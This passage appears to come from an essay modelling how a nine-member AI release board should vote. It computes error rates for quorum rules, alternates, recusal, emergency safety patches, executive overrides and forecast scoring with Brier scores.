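- A release needs six yes votes, however many members attend.
- The quorum is six, including at least one independent member and one safety evaluator.
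- Every member has a named alternate from the same category, who receives the papers at the same time.
- Nobody may hold a free proxy.
- Everyone votes at once, and members who vote no give written reasons.
- The chief executive may override the board but must explain why in writing to the board of directors.

If each member attends 80% of the time and no alternates are available, 89% of meetings are valid. With one safety evaluator on the board instead of two, the share would fall to 75%, because no meeting could reach quorum without that person.

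Alternates make approval of safe models much more likely. If an absent member's alternate is also available 80% of the time, somebody fills each seat 96% of the time. False rejections then fall from 61.5% to 33.7%, while false approvals rise from 0.8% to 2.1%. Under the same assumptions about harms and prior odds, the average harm per proposal falls from 0.35 to 0.27.

This benefit takes extra preparation time. If the papers take four hours to study, nine alternates spend a total of 36 hours on every release, although on average fewer than two of them are needed at the meeting.

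### A launch deadline with three absences

Suppose three members cannot attend the last meeting before a planned launch. Without alternates, the other six would have to be unanimous, and the board would reject 88% of safe models. With three alternates as accurate as the members they replace, the error rates would be the same as with full attendance.

Alternates who prepare in a hurry may be less accurate. If they are right only 60% of the time, the board approves 4.2% of unsafe models and rejects 34.9% of safe ones, and the average harm is 0.38. The board could instead wait a week for the absent members. If delaying a safe model does a fifth as much harm as rejecting it, the average harm including the delay is 0.36, so waiting is slightly better. Waiting is worse if the delay does more than about a quarter as much harm as rejecting the model.

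The deadline may also influence how members vote. The design fails badly if all four company leaders vote yes to protect the launch, because the proposal then needs only two more votes.

| Company leaders who always vote yes | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 25.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The composition quorum does not prevent this, because independent members can attend and lose the vote. Replacing two of the four leaders with independent members would help much more. But the company would have to find qualified outsiders and give them confidential information, and the board would have fewer members who know how the product works.

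### A recused safety lead

If the safety lead designed the safeguards that the board is judging, the lead should withdraw. The other safety evaluator still satisfies the composition quorum. Recusal removes a possible bias but may also remove the board's best judge. In the table, the other eight members are each right 70% of the time.

| What happens to the safety lead's vote | False approvals | False rejections | Average harm |
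|---|---|---|---|
| The lead votes without bias and is right 90% of the time | 1.6% | 22.0% | 0.19 |
| An alternate votes and is right 70% of the time | 2.5% | 27.0% | 0.26 |
| Nobody fills the seat | 1.1% | 44.8% | 0.28 |
| The lead votes yes whatever the evidence | 5.8% | 19.4% | 0.39 |

Under these assumptions, replacing the lead with an alternate is worthwhile if the chance that the lead would vote yes regardless is above a threshold of just over one third. The board can keep some of the lead's knowledge by having them answer questions in the meeting and leave before the discussion. The lead still has some influence, since a persuasive answer can mislead the other members as well as inform them.

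The alternate should not be one of the lead's subordinates, who may be reluctant to find fault with their manager's work. In a small company, that could mean paying an outside specialist to be available for every release.

### An urgent safety patch

Suppose users have found a way around a released model's safeguards, and engineers have written a patch. Under the rules above, the patch would have to wait for papers, a quorum and six yes votes while the faulty version stayed in use.

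The board could authorise either of two on-call members to approve a patch. If nine in ten patches are sound and each member judges correctly 70% of the time, the results for 100 patches are as follows.

| Rule | Sound patches approved | Faulty patches approved |
|---|---|---|
| Six yes votes out of nine | 66 | 0.3 |
| Either of two members on call | 82 | 5.1 |
| Both members on call | 44 | 0.9 |

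Letting either member approve puts about 16 more sound patches into use, along with about five more faulty ones. On these numbers alone, the change is worthwhile if releasing a faulty patch does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. The case is stronger in practice, because members on call can decide within hours and engineers can often reverse a faulty patch.

The exception for emergency approvals should cover only changes that restrict a model or repair its safeguards, and the full board should review each use within a few days. Otherwise, a team facing a deadline could describe a new feature as a patch. The review takes time, but it shows whether emergency approvals are becoming routine, as they did at the financial firms where the figure was almost 20%.

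The board also needs a different rule for withdrawing a model. If withdrawal took six votes, members who were each right 70% of the time would withdraw an unsafe model 73% of the time. If it took four, they would do so 97.5% of the time, but they would also withdraw 27% of safe models, which would disrupt the users who rely on them.

### A chief executive who disagrees

Suppose only four of the nine members vote yes and the chief executive wants to release the model anyway. The written reasons will help directors or investigators later, but they do not stop the release. If the chief executive overrides the board whenever they personally judge a model safe, the board mostly loses its ability to prevent false approvals.

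Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let the company's directors override an external board if they reach the same majority as that board. The same idea could work here if the chief executive needed the support of six of the nine directors. The table assumes the chief executive and the directors are each right 70% of the time and judge independently.

| Who can override an objection | False approvals | False rejections | Average harm |
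|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.5% | 27.0% | 0.26 |
| The chief executive alone | 31.8% | 8.1% | 1.63 |
| The chief executive with six of nine directors | 3.3% | 13.2% | 0.23 |

The last rule does best because the directors independently review models that the board may have rejected by mistake. If the directors trust the chief executive instead, the error rates are the same as when the chief executive decides alone. The rule would also send about 24% of all proposals to the directors, who would need time and technical advice to judge them.

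A chief executive frustrated by a board's objections might abolish the board instead of overriding it. Schuett and colleagues note that senior management can disband an internal board at its discretion. An external board may not last either. Google closed its outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. At Axon, nine of the ethics board's 11 members resigned after the company announced, without first consulting them, plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools.

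A separate legal structure offers more protection. Meta, for example, funds a trust, which funds the company that manages Meta's Oversight Board. But outsiders may take longer to get information, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment.

### Faults that the board cannot see

The design does little to improve the evidence itself, so a flawed report could still mislead all nine members.

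*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an internal team test the model, restrict access to it and write a report, which an independent board would use to make the final decision. The board could also ask outside experts for advice. This division prevents the testers from approving their own work, but the board still depends on their report unless it seeks a second opinion. A second team with its own tests would reduce this dependence but would require more staff, computing power and time.

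Stix and colleagues want their board to decide before the company's staff start using a model. The nine-member board described here votes only on public release, and in the Hugging Face case that vote would have come too late. Adding a vote before internal use would at least double the number of decisions its members have to prepare for.

### Scoring members' forecasts

A board can start to measure its members' accuracy by asking them for forecasts. Before the discussion, each member writes down the probability that the model will cause a defined harm if released with the proposed safeguards. The harm must be defined precisely enough for everyone to agree later whether it occurred. An example is a cyberattack within 12 months in which the model gave essential help and the damage exceeded $10 million.

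The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The table shows the calculation for one member and four releases.

| Release | Forecast | Did the harm occur? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | No | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
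| 3 | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 20% | Yes | 0.6400 |

The squared errors add up to 0.6529, so the member's Brier score is 0.163. A colleague who wrote 5% every time would score 0.228, and one who always wrote zero would score 0.25. The member does better than both because their highest forecast was for the release that caused harm.

The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is *p* and a member writes *f*, the expected score is

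*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. The reward can be very small, however. A member who believes the risk is 10% but writes 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.0081. Pressure to support a launch could easily outweigh that, so the company should not let managers see individual forecasts before the vote.

When a harm is rare, it takes many releases to tell which members forecast it well. If each release has a 1% chance of causing the harm, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 20 will cause it. In that case, a member who always forecast 0% would have a perfect score, and a member who correctly forecast 1% every time would score slightly worse.

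The next table compares a member who always writes the true probability with one who writes five times that. It shows how many releases are needed for the accurate member's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| True chance of harm per release | Forecast that is five times too high | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9 |
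| 1% | 5% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 999 |

A company with ten major releases a year would need about ten years to tell the two members apart if the risk were 1%, and about a century if it were 0.1%. By then the members and the technology would have changed many times. The board also never sees how the models it rejects would have performed, so its record leaves out the models that worried members most.

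Members could also forecast more common events, such as whether an outside tester will defeat the main safeguard within 30 days. If that happens after one release in ten, differences in members' forecasting accuracy may show within a year. But a member who predicts these failures well may still predict catastrophes poorly, because a catastrophe depends on what attackers do and how well their victims can respond.

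The forecasts are useful even before anyone can score them. If eight members write 1% and one writes 30%, the chair can ask the member who wrote 30% to explain before the others defend their view. The reason may be a misunderstanding or a test result that the other eight overlooked.
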